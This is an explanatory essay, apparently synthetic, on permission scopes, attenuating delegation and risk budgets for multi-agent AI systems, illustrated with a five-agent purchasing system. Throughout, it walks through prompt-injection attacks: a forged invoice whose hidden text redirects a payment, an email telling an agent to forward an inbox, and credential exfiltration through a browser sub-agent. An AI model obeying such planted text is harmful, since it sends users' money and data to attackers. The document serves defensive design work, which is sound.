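# Permission scopes and risk budgets for agents with different permissions in one system

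## Several agents, different permissions, one system

A permission scope is the set of actions a system lets an AI agent take and the resources and kinds of data it lets the agent use. A risk budget caps the total probability or amount of harm allowed from an agent or a whole system of agents over a task or period. Companies need both limits because an agent acts with somebody else's money, files and name, and can go wrong. Setting these limits is harder when several agents with different permissions share a job, because an agent that lacks a permission may be able to hand the work to one that has it.

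An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools. A tool is any function outside the model that reads, writes, sends or computes something, such as a database query, a mail program or a payment interface. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model takes in its context (the text in front of it) and proposes an action, other software carries out the action, and the result joins the context for the next proposal. Nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide for Australia's industry department, defines an agent by this loop, so a single prompt or a fixed workflow does not qualify.

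### A purchasing system with five agents

Suppose a manufacturer delegates its purchasing to five agents. An orchestrator divides each job among four sub-agents, each with its own permissions.

| Agent | What the system lets it do | A typical assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Hand tasks to the other four and read their replies | Settle this month's invoice from a steel supplier |
| Reader | Open supplier mail and web pages, but change nothing | Find the invoice and the amount due |
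| Records agent | Open confidential contracts | Look up the price agreed with that supplier |
| Messenger | Send mail outside the company | Ask the supplier about a difference of $400 |
| Payments agent | Pay invoices of up to $10,000 each | Pay this one |

Such systems are somewhat ahead of common practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few had deliberately connected their agents. The main exceptions were coding tools that start extra agents for parts of a task, and some customer-service systems in which one agent routes a query to a specialist agent.

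The middle column lists permission scopes. Muruaga defines a scope as four sets: resources, types of action, classes of data, and forbidden combinations of actions. For the records agent, the first three would be the contract archive, reading, and data up to the class "confidential". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which a scope can specify an action (deleting a document), a resource (medical data), or both (editing a budget report). A scope that specifies only an action can be very broad. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an ordinary permission to send email does not specify the recipient, the content or the task.

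The right-hand column lists each agent's assignment, the work that somebody has told it to do, which is usually narrower than its permission scope. The messenger could write to anyone in the world, but its assignment is to ask one supplier one question. Muruaga therefore asks of every action both whether the agent may take it and whether it relates to the declared task. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request, even if the agent's permissions would allow it. The paper concedes that this smallest set is often unknown beforehand, so the definition is good but difficult to enforce.

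Delegation means that a person or an agent gives a task to another agent, with or without the authority to carry it out. In the purchasing system, the payments agent already has permission to pay, so the orchestrator gives it only the task. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes a case in which the orchestrator also passes on authority. The orchestrator has authority over confidential contracts and issues a narrower grant to a second agent, which may format a summary for the user and do little else. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the system rejects the grant before the second agent's model has proposed anything. The system therefore needs one rule for what an agent may do now and another for what authority it may pass on.

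The reader agent is the most exposed to strangers. Any supplier can write to it, and anyone with a website can publish text that it might read. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in such material, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Ji and colleagues describe how hostile instructions can arrive through the user's own message, the result of a tool call, a document retrieved from a database, or a message from another agent. The last route matters a good deal here because the records agent never opens outside mail, but it receives tasks that the orchestrator wrote after reading the reader agent's summary of that mail.

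A reference monitor is software outside the model that checks every action the model proposes and decides whether to allow it. The agent cannot skip this check, whereas the model can ignore a written instruction such as "always ask before deleting", which is why Muruaga regards such an instruction as no real safeguard. The monitor has to establish which agent is acting (authentication) and then, separately, whether that agent may take this action for this person and task (authorization). Surapani and colleagues insist on separating the two because an agent with valid credentials may still not be authorized to do what it proposes.

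A monitor that enforced the table above perfectly would stop the reader from paying anyone, but it would not prevent two kinds of failure that long predate language models.

### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the systems architect Norm Hardy tells what he called "a nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics to a file in SYSX about how people used the programming language, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

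The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A user who had no right to touch the billing file learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the place for his debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler cannot refuse to write in other directories, because users have good reasons to want output there. It cannot refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access. A special check for the billing file would leave other sensitive files unprotected, and somebody would have to extend it for each new one. Hardy concludes that the compiler "serves two masters". The company authorized it to write the statistics and the user authorized it to write the debugging output,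 but it had no way to indicate which authority it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found applications that needed more.

Hardy came to prefer capabilities as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would hand over a capability for his output file instead of its name. He could not hand over a capability for the billing file because he would never have had one.

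Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the story into a formal condition. A privilege is a pair (o, r), an operation on a resource, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges belonging to p. A confused deputy exists when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the requester lacks the privilege;
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy has it;
3. U sends D a request;
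4. D executes (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

In Hardy's case, o is writing and r is the billing file. Taken too literally, the condition would also apply to every bank clerk who fetches something from a vault that the customer cannot open. Gallo avoids this by counting operations a person has the right to cause among that person's privileges, along with those the person can perform directly. A purchasing manager may have no access to the payment interface but still have the right to have a genuine invoice paid, while someone who forges an invoice has no such right.

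The failure would also reach the purchasing system through a forged invoice. Suppose an attacker sends an invoice for $9,500 and writes in hidden text that the supplier has changed banks and the finance department has approved the new account. The reader repeats this in its summary, the orchestrator passes it on as a task, and the payments agent pays. Each agent stays within its scope, since the reader changes nothing, the orchestrator only assigns work, and the payment is under the cap. The money still goes to someone who had no right to cause the payment.

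Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this because developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind a prompt. Ji and colleagues used case studies to show that such attacks can arise in multi-agent systems.

### Pooled permissions

The other old failure, collusion, doesn't require a deputy with excess authority. *Application Collusion Attack on the Permission-Based Security Model* (Marforio, Francillon and Capkun, 2011) illustrates it with two phone apps. A contacts organiser may read the address book but not use the network, while a weather app may use the network but not read the address book. The phone's owner looks at each list of permissions, finds it reasonable and installs both apps. The organiser then passes the address book to the weather app, which sends it to a stranger.

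Marforio and colleagues argue that the attack follows from the assumption behind the whole permission model, that separately restricted apps can safely share a phone. It exploits no bug. The attack also works in the opposite direction. The weather app can fetch a false entry from the internet for the organiser to store in the address book, so that a fraudster's later call seems to come from someone the owner knows.

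The three researchers built working examples on Android. Some of their apps communicated through ordinary channels and others through covert ones, which are features that nobody designed to carry messages, such as the timing of a process. They also studied free apps in the Android market and found no colluding pairs, though many pairs had permissions that would have allowed collusion. *Wild Android collusions* (2016) gives Soundcomber, also a proof of concept, as the first documented example. One app, with access only to the microphone, listened to calls to telephone banking services and extracted the digits that the caller pressed. A second app sent them to a remote server. This early work shows that the attack is feasible but provides little evidence of how often anyone used it.

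*Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection* (Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal definition of collusion. Two or more apps collude if together they execute a sequence of actions that includes every step of a known threat and a communication between apps, with each app performing at least one step of the threat. Stealing information is the standard case. The definition also covers stealing money, where one app sends information to another that can use paid functions such as text messages, and misusing a service, where one app sends commands to another that controls part of the phone.

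In the purchasing system, the records agent can read confidential contracts and the messenger can write to people outside the company, so together they can leak a contract. On the phone, somebody had to build two apps that secretly passed data to each other. Here the orchestrator routinely passes results between agents, so a leak can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a manager might ask for a letter explaining to the steel supplier why its price is too high, and the letter might include the terms of a rival supplier's contract. The definition of Asăvoae and colleagues also covers this case, because it refers only to what the programs do, not to motive.

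Muruaga discusses the same leak with a single agent that holds both permissions, and calls it a confused-deputy problem at the level of combined actions. It seems better to treat the contract leak and the invoice fraud as separate kinds of failure, because they call for different checks. In the invoice fraud, one agent had all the authority the payment required, and a monitor could have caught the fraud by checking who had really requested it. In the contract leak, no sub-agent could have done the damage alone, and checking who made the request would not help, since the manager may be authorized both to read contracts and to write to suppliers.

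### From permissions to amounts of risk

Permissions determine whether an agent may do something, but not how often it may do it or what happens when many agents do it at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents, each with its own spending cap, that all watch the price of the same supplies. When the price jumps, they all decide to buy. Each purchase passes its own check, but together the purchases commit the company to a seven-figure position that no one approved.

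Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose a risk budget. Before an action takes effect, trusted software beneath the agents adds a charge for it to a running balance. The charge is an estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund, cancellation or recovery. If it would push the balance over the limit, the software refuses the action or refers it to someone with the authority to approve it. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a governance framework for military agents, similarly sets a limit on cumulative irreversible consequences, beyond which a human must reauthorize the agent. In that framework the agent itself maintains the running total, whereas Mohammadi and Bindschaedler keep it where a compromised model cannot alter it, a difference that bears on the argument for reference monitors. They say they have not solved how to work out the right charge.

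A risk budget differs from a budget for tokens (the units of text a model processes) or computing time. Those budgets limit the resources the system uses, but an agent can make a ruinous payment while using almost none.

Anyone who sets up the purchasing system therefore has three practical questions to settle. What may each agent do? How much risk may each one run, alone and together with the others? And what stops an agent from getting another to do what it may not do itself? Researchers and engineers have proposed five answers, which differ mainly in where they place the limit:

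- On the agent: the company fixes narrow permissions for each agent in advance, so that the reader cannot pay anyone whatever text it comes across.
- On the chain of delegation: authority may become narrower but never wider each time somebody passes it on, a rule known as attenuation, which *DelegateGuard* applies to every grant.
- On combinations of actions: a composition restriction forbids actions that are harmless separately and harmful together, such as opening a confidential contract and then writing to an outside address, and Muruaga would have software enforce it over the whole session.
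- On a shared account of risk: all the agents draw on one budget, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose, and the system refuses whatever would overdraw it.
- On a judgement at the moment of acting: the system grants a permission only when a particular action needs it, as in the just-in-time schemes that Surapani and colleagues review, or cuts back what an agent may currently use when an agent further up the chain becomes less trustworthy, the case that *Agent-ZTA* (2026) addresses.

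## The case for fixed, narrow permissions for each agent

The simplest of the five answers is to decide, before work starts, the minimum permissions each agent needs, and to grant nothing more. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle that every program and every user in any computer system should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Security engineers call this least privilege. A program with few privileges can do little damage, whether the cause is a bug, a mistake or an attacker.

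The principle suits language models because nobody can reliably predict what a model will do. Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that a model cannot reliably tell its operator's instructions from a stranger's. A reference monitor checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a list, so persuasive text that the agent has read does not change whether a given call is allowed.

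*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) states this advantage formally. In its security model, the attacker chooses the language model and can plant data in the services the agent uses. The system counts as secure if, at every step, the permissions in force cover every tool call that reaches a service. This condition doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so a company can work out the worst case from the scopes alone. A hijacked payments agent, for instance, can lose at most $10,000 per invoice, but its total loss is limited only if the scope also limits the number of invoices.

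Fixed scopes also let auditors look for problems before any agent runs. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes examining how the permissions of several agents in a company might combine, to identify the arrangements that need an approval step or a redesign. Zhu and colleagues audited commercial products. They compared the permissions requested by ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors (links to services such as Gmail) with the minimum that the tools on offer needed. Six connectors requested too much. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had access to 50 methods (operations that a service offers to other software) when 32 would have been enough. It could change and delete mail, although its interface advertised only reading. The companies may have changed these settings since late 2025.

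The problem goes well beyond a few connectors. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are add-on packages that equip an agent for a kind of task, and judged 6,590 of them over-privileged.

### Scopes for the purchasing system

A scope should specify more than a list of tools. Surapani and colleagues describe each tool call by the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope and the time. An attacker can exploit any of these that the company leaves unrestricted.

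Permissions also need a separate rule for when they expire. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorizing each call correctly and keeping an agent's privileges minimal over its whole life. For example, the payments agent may need permission to pay the steel supplier on Monday but no longer need it by Friday.

One possible set of scopes for the five agents looks like this:

| Agent | Tools | Resources and limits on arguments | Data it may receive | Spending cap | Expiry |
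|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Assign a task, read a reply | The four named sub-agents only | Invoice details and the agreed price | $0 | End of the job |
| Reader | Open a message, open a web page | Purchasing inbox; web addresses on a company list | Supplier mail and public pages | $0 | End of the job |
| Records agent | Read a contract | Contracts with the supplier named in the job | Confidential | $0 | After one lookup |
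| Messenger | Send a message | That supplier's registered address; no attachments | Facts the supplier already has | $0 | After one message |
| Payments agent | Pay an invoice | Bank account in the supplier register; one payment per invoice number | Payment details | $10,000 for the job | After payment, or at the end of the day |

The forged invoice for $9,500 would fail here because the attacker's bank account is not in the register and the payments agent cannot add it. However, a registered supplier could still bill the company for steel it never delivered. The tool, account and amount would all be within the agent's permissions, and no permission scope can establish whether the steel arrived.

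Some entries are also easier to enforce than others. The monitor can read a recipient or an amount directly from the tool call. But to keep confidential terms out of the messenger's letter, it has to track where the words came from, so the text must keep a label showing its source through every summary.

### Templates, task policies and automatic derivation

The table is a set of role templates. Someone at the company writes each scope once, and the system fills in the supplier and invoice number for each job. A security team can review five templates properly, and the templates don't change from day to day. Their weakness is that each one has to be broad enough to cover every job the role might do.

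A policy for each task can be much narrower. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that sending email is legitimate when the user has asked for an update to a colleague, but dangerous when the user has asked only for a summary of unread mail. A policy that allows both tasks therefore permits too much for the second. Writing a new policy by hand for every request would take up the time the agent was supposed to save, so Shi and colleagues have a language model write it.

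Zhu and colleagues instead compute the permissions from the agent's plan and the service's documentation. Neither method necessarily finds the smallest set of permissions the job needs, and some researchers doubt that anyone can find that set in advance.

Role templates and task policies can also work together. In Progent, a company can write generic policies that apply to every task and take priority over the task policy. An action that a generic policy forbids stays forbidden even if the language model writes a task policy that would allow it.

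### Progent

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids calls that meet them. When the agent proposes a call, the software checks the forbidding rules first and then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule. The agent receives an error message explaining why a call was blocked, so it can try another way to finish the task.

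The language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before any outside text has come in. This policy often proves too narrow, because the agent learns what the task involves as it goes along. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
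2. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes a second policy that also allows reading mail, looking up the account and posting to Slack.
3. The agent finds the user's Slack name, and a third policy allows posts to that name only.
4. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the model, it proposes a policy that allows sending email.

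In both the second and fourth steps, text from outside leads to a request for more permissions, but only one of the requests is legitimate. Progent does not try to tell them apart automatically. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and otherwise an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true, determines which it is. Narrowings take effect at once, while expansions wait for approval. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

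Progent reduced the success rate of prompt injection attacks on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o both acting as the agent and writing the policies. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work, the rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, which has ten agent scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent.

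These headline figures are weak evidence about monotonic confinement, because Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by setting the system to approve every expansion, so the formal guarantee ruled nothing out. The figures measure how well GPT-4o wrote policies. In a test closer to fixed permissions, they switched updates off so that the first policy stayed in force throughout, and the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. Most of the protection thus came from a narrow scope that the system set before the agent read anything. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but this assumed a reviewer who would recognise and refuse a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would not have many requests to read.

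Gains in current systems are likely to be smaller, for two reasons. First, GPT-4o is an old model, and models that resist attacks better leave less room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Second, the test left out two attacks that tried to make the agent book a different, legitimate hotel. Progent cannot stop these because the agent stays within its permissions. A supplier who planted text to win an order from the purchasing system would be making much the same kind of attack.

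*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which appeared before Progent's May 2026 revision, objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that hostile text might lead the update mechanism to relax those policies. The solver answers the second objection if somebody refuses the bad expansions. The first still stands, because Progent enforces whatever policy it is given, even a bad one.

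Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a system with a coordinator and six specialist sub-agents, including one for banking, one for email and files, and one for the web. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the researchers applied a single policy to the whole system because all the agents worked for the same user. They recommend separate policies for agents with very different permissions, as in the purchasing system, but did not test them. The result therefore supports narrow permissions for the system as a whole, but does not show what setting them separately for each agent would add.

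### MiniScope

MiniScope keeps the language model out of decisions about permissions. It builds on OAuth, the standard that lets people give one application access to their account on another without sharing their password. Each service groups its methods into OAuth scopes, such as "read calendar", and publishes which methods each scope authorizes.

MiniScope builds a hierarchy from this list, ranking one scope above another if it includes all of the other's methods. The scopes' names don't reliably show which is broader, since a scope that sounds general sometimes covers fewer methods than one that sounds specific.

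The agent starts with no permissions and submits a plan of the calls it wants to make. Many calls can run under several scopes (24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can), so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the best total. MiniScope treats the choice as an optimisation problem. For each scope v, let x(v) be 1 if the system requests it and 0 if it does not. The solver minimises

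Σ cost(v) · x(v),

on condition that the chosen scopes cover every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it authorizes. If the user has already granted some scopes, the solver keeps them and looks for the smallest addition.

The user then sees a prompt for any missing permission and can allow it once, for the session or always, or refuse it. Suppose a user asks the agent to answer an email about next week's event. The agent requests read-only access and opens the message, which contains an instruction to delete the email after replying. The agent's new plan needs permission to delete, so MiniScope prompts the user again, and the user can see that the request goes beyond the task. A separate checker compares every call with the granted permissions and adds the user's real credentials only if the call passes, so the agent never holds them.

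Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, with between 32 and 247 methods each. They generated the user requests with a language model because real ones would have raised privacy problems. They also had five other models choose the minimum scopes for the same plans. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver in 70 to 83% of cases, while the two open-source models did so in only 20 to 34%. The stronger models mostly erred by granting too much access. On plans that involved several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices allowed on average 1.47 times as many methods as the solver's. MiniScope added 1 to 6% to the running time.

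The comparison favours the solver because its own answer defined what counted as correct. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether there is only one best answer. Two sets of permissions may both be impossible to trim further, even though neither contains the other. Choosing the set with fewer methods is then arbitrary, because a method that deletes a mailbox counts the same as one that lists its folders. Zhu and colleagues do allow measures other than a simple count, and a company could give deletion a much higher weight.

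MiniScope is also coarser than Progent. It merges scopes that cover the same methods even when they apply to different resources, such as public events and the user's own events. It does not check the arguments of a call, so an agent with permission to send mail can send it to anyone. Zhu and colleagues chose this coarser design because finer permissions mean more prompts, and people who see too many prompts approve them without reading them. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A simulated user who always chose "always allow" soon stopped seeing prompts, and by then the agent held every permission it had ever asked for.

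### Abilities to keep apart

Both systems are designed to find the smallest scope that fits an agent's existing job. A designer can also ask whether one agent should have that job at all. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instruction to fetch the data and send it out. The outgoing message may be hard to notice, since a request to load an image from a website can carry stolen text in its address. The reader agent in the table may therefore open only web addresses from a company list.

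Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta altogether. He distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because he considers that rate a failing grade in web security, where attackers can keep trying.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

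- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it changes the state of something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three properties must not work autonomously. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability because it includes payments and deletions, so the rule also applies to attacks that steal no data.

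Meta describes three ways an email assistant could satisfy the rule, each leaving it with only two of the three properties. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change configuration during a session, for example by searching the web first and then permanently losing the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, because an agent with only two of the properties can still have far more access than it needs.

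The rule leads fairly directly to a division of labour like the one in the purchasing system, where the reader has only property A, the records agent only B and the messenger only C. The payments agent has both B and C but receives no mail.

This is much less safe than it looks if the agents exchange ordinary prose. A hidden instruction can reach the orchestrator through the reader's summary, as the forged invoice did, and the records agent and the messenger can then carry it out. Each sub-agent has followed the rule in its own session, but the system still has all three properties. Willison has reported a demonstration of such an attack, in which a poisoned web page led Google's Antigravity coding tool to collect credentials and send them out through a browser sub-agent.

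The split therefore helps only as far as the designer restricts what passes between the agents. The reader could return four fixed fields (supplier number, invoice number, amount and date) and no free text. An attacker could still falsify the amount, but could not get a sentence through to the orchestrator. The payments agent could take the bank account from the register and ignore any account in its instructions. Such restrictions make the system less flexible, because the reader could no longer report that a supplier had apologised for a late delivery. Some researchers would rather let the agents communicate freely and forbid dangerous combinations across the whole system.

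### What agent software does by default

The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that an agent start with minimal scopes and request more when it needs them. Products handle permissions in different ways. According to Zhu and colleagues, in late 2025 Claude showed the user every call to a custom tool server and waited for approval. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran low-risk operations without asking and requested approval only for risky ones, such as network access. The ready-made connectors in ChatGPT and Claude asked only once, when the user connected the service. People who built their own agents had to set the permissions themselves, and often granted too many because it was convenient.

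Software for building agents tends to control only which tools an agent can use. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which gives agents access to payment functions. All three let developers choose an agent's tools, but by default none checked each call with its actual arguments before carrying it out. A developer who gave the payments agent its one tool would have filled in only the second column of the table above. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also warns companies about the difference between having access and being authorized for a particular action.

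If a sub-agent shares its parent's permissions, dividing the work does not limit the damage, because an attacker who hijacks any one agent gets all of those permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, an add-on for the open-source coding toolkit Pi that avoids this. Pi lets extensions inspect and block each tool call before it runs, but someone has to supply the rules. CapScope first sets a ceiling on permissions for the whole task, before the agents have seen any text from the code repository. To create a sub-agent, the orchestrator has to state its role, subtask and permissions. The sub-agent keeps its permissions in a store separate from the orchestrator's. The orchestrator's model still proposes how much authority to hand over, so the ceiling matters most when that model has already read hostile text.

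## The case for authority that only shrinks when delegated

Under a fixed scope, an agent's permissions don't depend on who is behind a request. The payments agent may pay a $9,500 invoice if the amount and the account pass its checks, whether the purchasing manager wanted the payment or a stranger's text prompted it. On the second view, authority depends on the whole chain from a person to the agent about to act. Attenuation applies at every link, so the agent may do only what every person and agent before it in the chain was allowed to do.

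### Permission re-delegation on Android

*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) studied the problem on phones. An app re-delegates a permission when it uses that permission on behalf of another app that lacks it. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, except that the authority comes from the phone's owner, who approved the permission for the first app but not for the second.

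The researchers collected 872 apps: the 16 that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free ones and the 100 most popular paid ones. They classed 320 of them (37%) as at risk, meaning that the app held permissions and had an unprotected component that other apps could call in the background. An at-risk app is not necessarily vulnerable, so they traced paths through the system apps' code from public entry points to restricted functions, then built 15 working attacks on 5 of the 16 system apps. An app with no permissions could make the Settings app switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off, because Settings accepted the same messages from any app as from its own buttons. It could also make the Desk Clock start an alarm with no end time. The search tool missed some kinds of path, so the true number of possible attacks was probably higher.

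Few developers guarded against this. In a random sample of 50 apps with public components, only one checked its callers to protect such a component. Felt and colleagues explain that the harm does not fall on the deputy app, so its developer has little reason to prevent it. They therefore put their defence in the operating system. They call it IPC Inspection, where IPC stands for inter-process communication, the messages that running programs exchange. When an app receives a message from a less privileged app, the system reduces the recipient's permissions. It then refuses a restricted call if any app in the chain of influence lacks the required permission.

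On Android, the rule that authority can only shrink when delegated stopped every attack the researchers had built. They expected most apps to need few changes, but some to need more permissions. An app that used to rely on another app's access now has to ask the owner for its own, so the rule can leave more apps with privileges even though it is meant to contain them.

### The scope algebra of the Agentic Principal Chain

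Muruaga applies the same idea to agents in a model called the Agentic Principal Chain. The chain starts with a person, p₀, and continues through an orchestrator, p₁, to one or more sub-agents. Each has one of Muruaga's four-part scopes, S = (R, A, D, X), for resources, action types, data classes and forbidden pairs of actions. Two scopes combine as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

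The first three sets keep only what both scopes allow. The fourth keeps every prohibition from either scope, and since more prohibitions mean less freedom, the result is never wider than S₁ or S₂. At each hop, trusted software combines the parent's current scope with a template for the delegate's role:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Suppose the purchasing manager gives the orchestrator authority over everything needed to handle the steel supplier's invoice, and the orchestrator delegates the price check to the records agent.

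| | Orchestrator's scope for this job | Template for the records agent | Records agent's scope for this job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Steel contract, supplier's mail address, supplier's bank account | Steel contract, aluminium contract, price list | Steel contract |
| Actions | Read contract, send mail outside, pay | Read contract, edit contract | Read contract |
| Data classes | Public, internal, confidential | Internal, confidential | Internal, confidential |
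| Forbidden pairs | Read contract + send mail outside | Read contract + edit contract | Both pairs |

The records agent loses access to the aluminium contract because this job does not concern that contract, and it loses the ability to edit because the orchestrator never had it. The agent can neither send mail nor edit, so neither forbidden pair constrains it directly, but it would pass on both prohibitions with any authority it delegated. Combining scopes in a different order gives the same result, and repeating a scope changes nothing, so nobody can gain authority by routing a task through extra agents.

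A gateway between the agents and their tools holds a signed record of the scope, narrows the scope at each delegation without input from the agents, and refuses any action outside it.

However, the chain covers only delegation, and agents can also influence each other through replies. When the reader summarises a forged invoice, it sends the summary to the orchestrator as a reply, which does not narrow anyone's scope. The payments agent's chain runs from the manager through the orchestrator and never includes the reader. If a company applied the Android rule to every message, including replies, the orchestrator would lose any permissions the reader lacked. That would block genuine invoices as well as forged ones. Muruaga has to handle such cases with other checks, on the declared task and on combinations of actions.

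### Why reachable damage cannot grow

The algebra leads to a theorem about the damage a hijacked agent can do. The company gives every resource r a damage score, blast(r), between 0 and 1. By default the score is a weighted average of how many people and systems the damage would affect (40%), how irreversible it would be (40%) and how sensitive the data are (20%). In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a production database 0.88.

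Each agent also has a ceiling on cumulative damage and a record of how much its chain has already spent. Writing R(i) for the resources in the scope of agent i, its reachable damage is the set

BR(i) = R(i) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ ceiling(i) − spent(i)}

In other words, it consists of the resources that the agent may touch and whose scores still fit within its remaining budget. The theorem states that BR(i) ⊆ BR(i−1) at every hop. The proof needs three facts:

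1. R(i) ⊆ R(i−1), because delegation intersects the resources.
2. ceiling(i) ≤ ceiling(i−1), because ceilings may only fall along the chain.
3. spent(i) ≥ spent(i−1), because the delegate inherits what its parent has spent.

The second and third facts imply that ceiling(i) − spent(i) ≤ ceiling(i−1) − spent(i−1). Any resource in BR(i) belongs to R(i) and therefore to R(i−1). Its score fits within the delegate's remaining budget, so it also fits within the parent's, which is at least as large. The resource therefore belongs to BR(i−1). The same argument applies at every hop, so no agent can reach more than the person at the start of the chain can.

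A delegate must inherit what its parent has already spent, or the parent can get around its own limit by delegating. Suppose the orchestrator has a ceiling of 1.0 and has spent 0.65. It has 0.35 left, so it cannot reach a shared document with a score of 0.40. Muruaga's default gives a delegate 70% of its parent's ceiling, here 0.7. A delegate that started with nothing spent could reach the document, but one that inherits the 0.65 has only 0.05 left. The default is strict, since an agent that has spent 70% of its ceiling can no longer delegate anything with a positive score.

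The Blast Radius Monotonicity theorem rules out growth in an agent's blast radius through delegation but does not require any reduction, so if every role template is as broad as the manager's own scope, the last agent can reach as much as the first. The theorem compares each agent only with its own parent, so it does not settle how several sub-agents of one orchestrator should divide a budget. It also depends on the scores being consistent and the gateway being secure. Muruaga's program gave the expected answer in all 99 delegation scenarios written to test it. This is evidence that the code follows the rules, but it does not show that companies can set those rules well.

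### Credentials that can only narrow

Every delegation passes through Muruaga's gateway. When agents work across several companies or services, there may be no single gateway that handles every delegation, so the credential itself has to carry the limits. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) shows how to do this with little computation. A macaroon is a credential that lets any holder add restrictions, called caveats, but not remove them.

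It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short tag. Nobody can produce the right tag without the key, or work back from the tag to the key. Suppose the payment service has a secret key K and issues a macaroon with a random identifier n. The orchestrator receives a version limited to one supplier and narrows it to one invoice before passing it on:

- t₀ = HMAC(K, n)
- t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "supplier = steel")
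- t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "invoice = 4711")

Each tag is the key for the next. The macaroon that the payments agent receives contains n, the two caveats and only the last tag, t₂. To remove the invoice caveat, the agent would need t₁, which it cannot compute from t₂. The payment service knows K, so it can recompute the series, compare the result with t₂ and check that both caveats hold. The orchestrator did not have to ask the service for a new credential.

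A caveat may also require fresh proof from a third party, such as an approval service run by the finance department. But a macaroon is a bearer credential, so anyone who has it can use it unless a caveat ties it to a specific user or device. The orchestrator also keeps its own, broader macaroon, so narrowing the payments agent's macaroon limits the damage if that agent is hijacked, but not if the orchestrator is.

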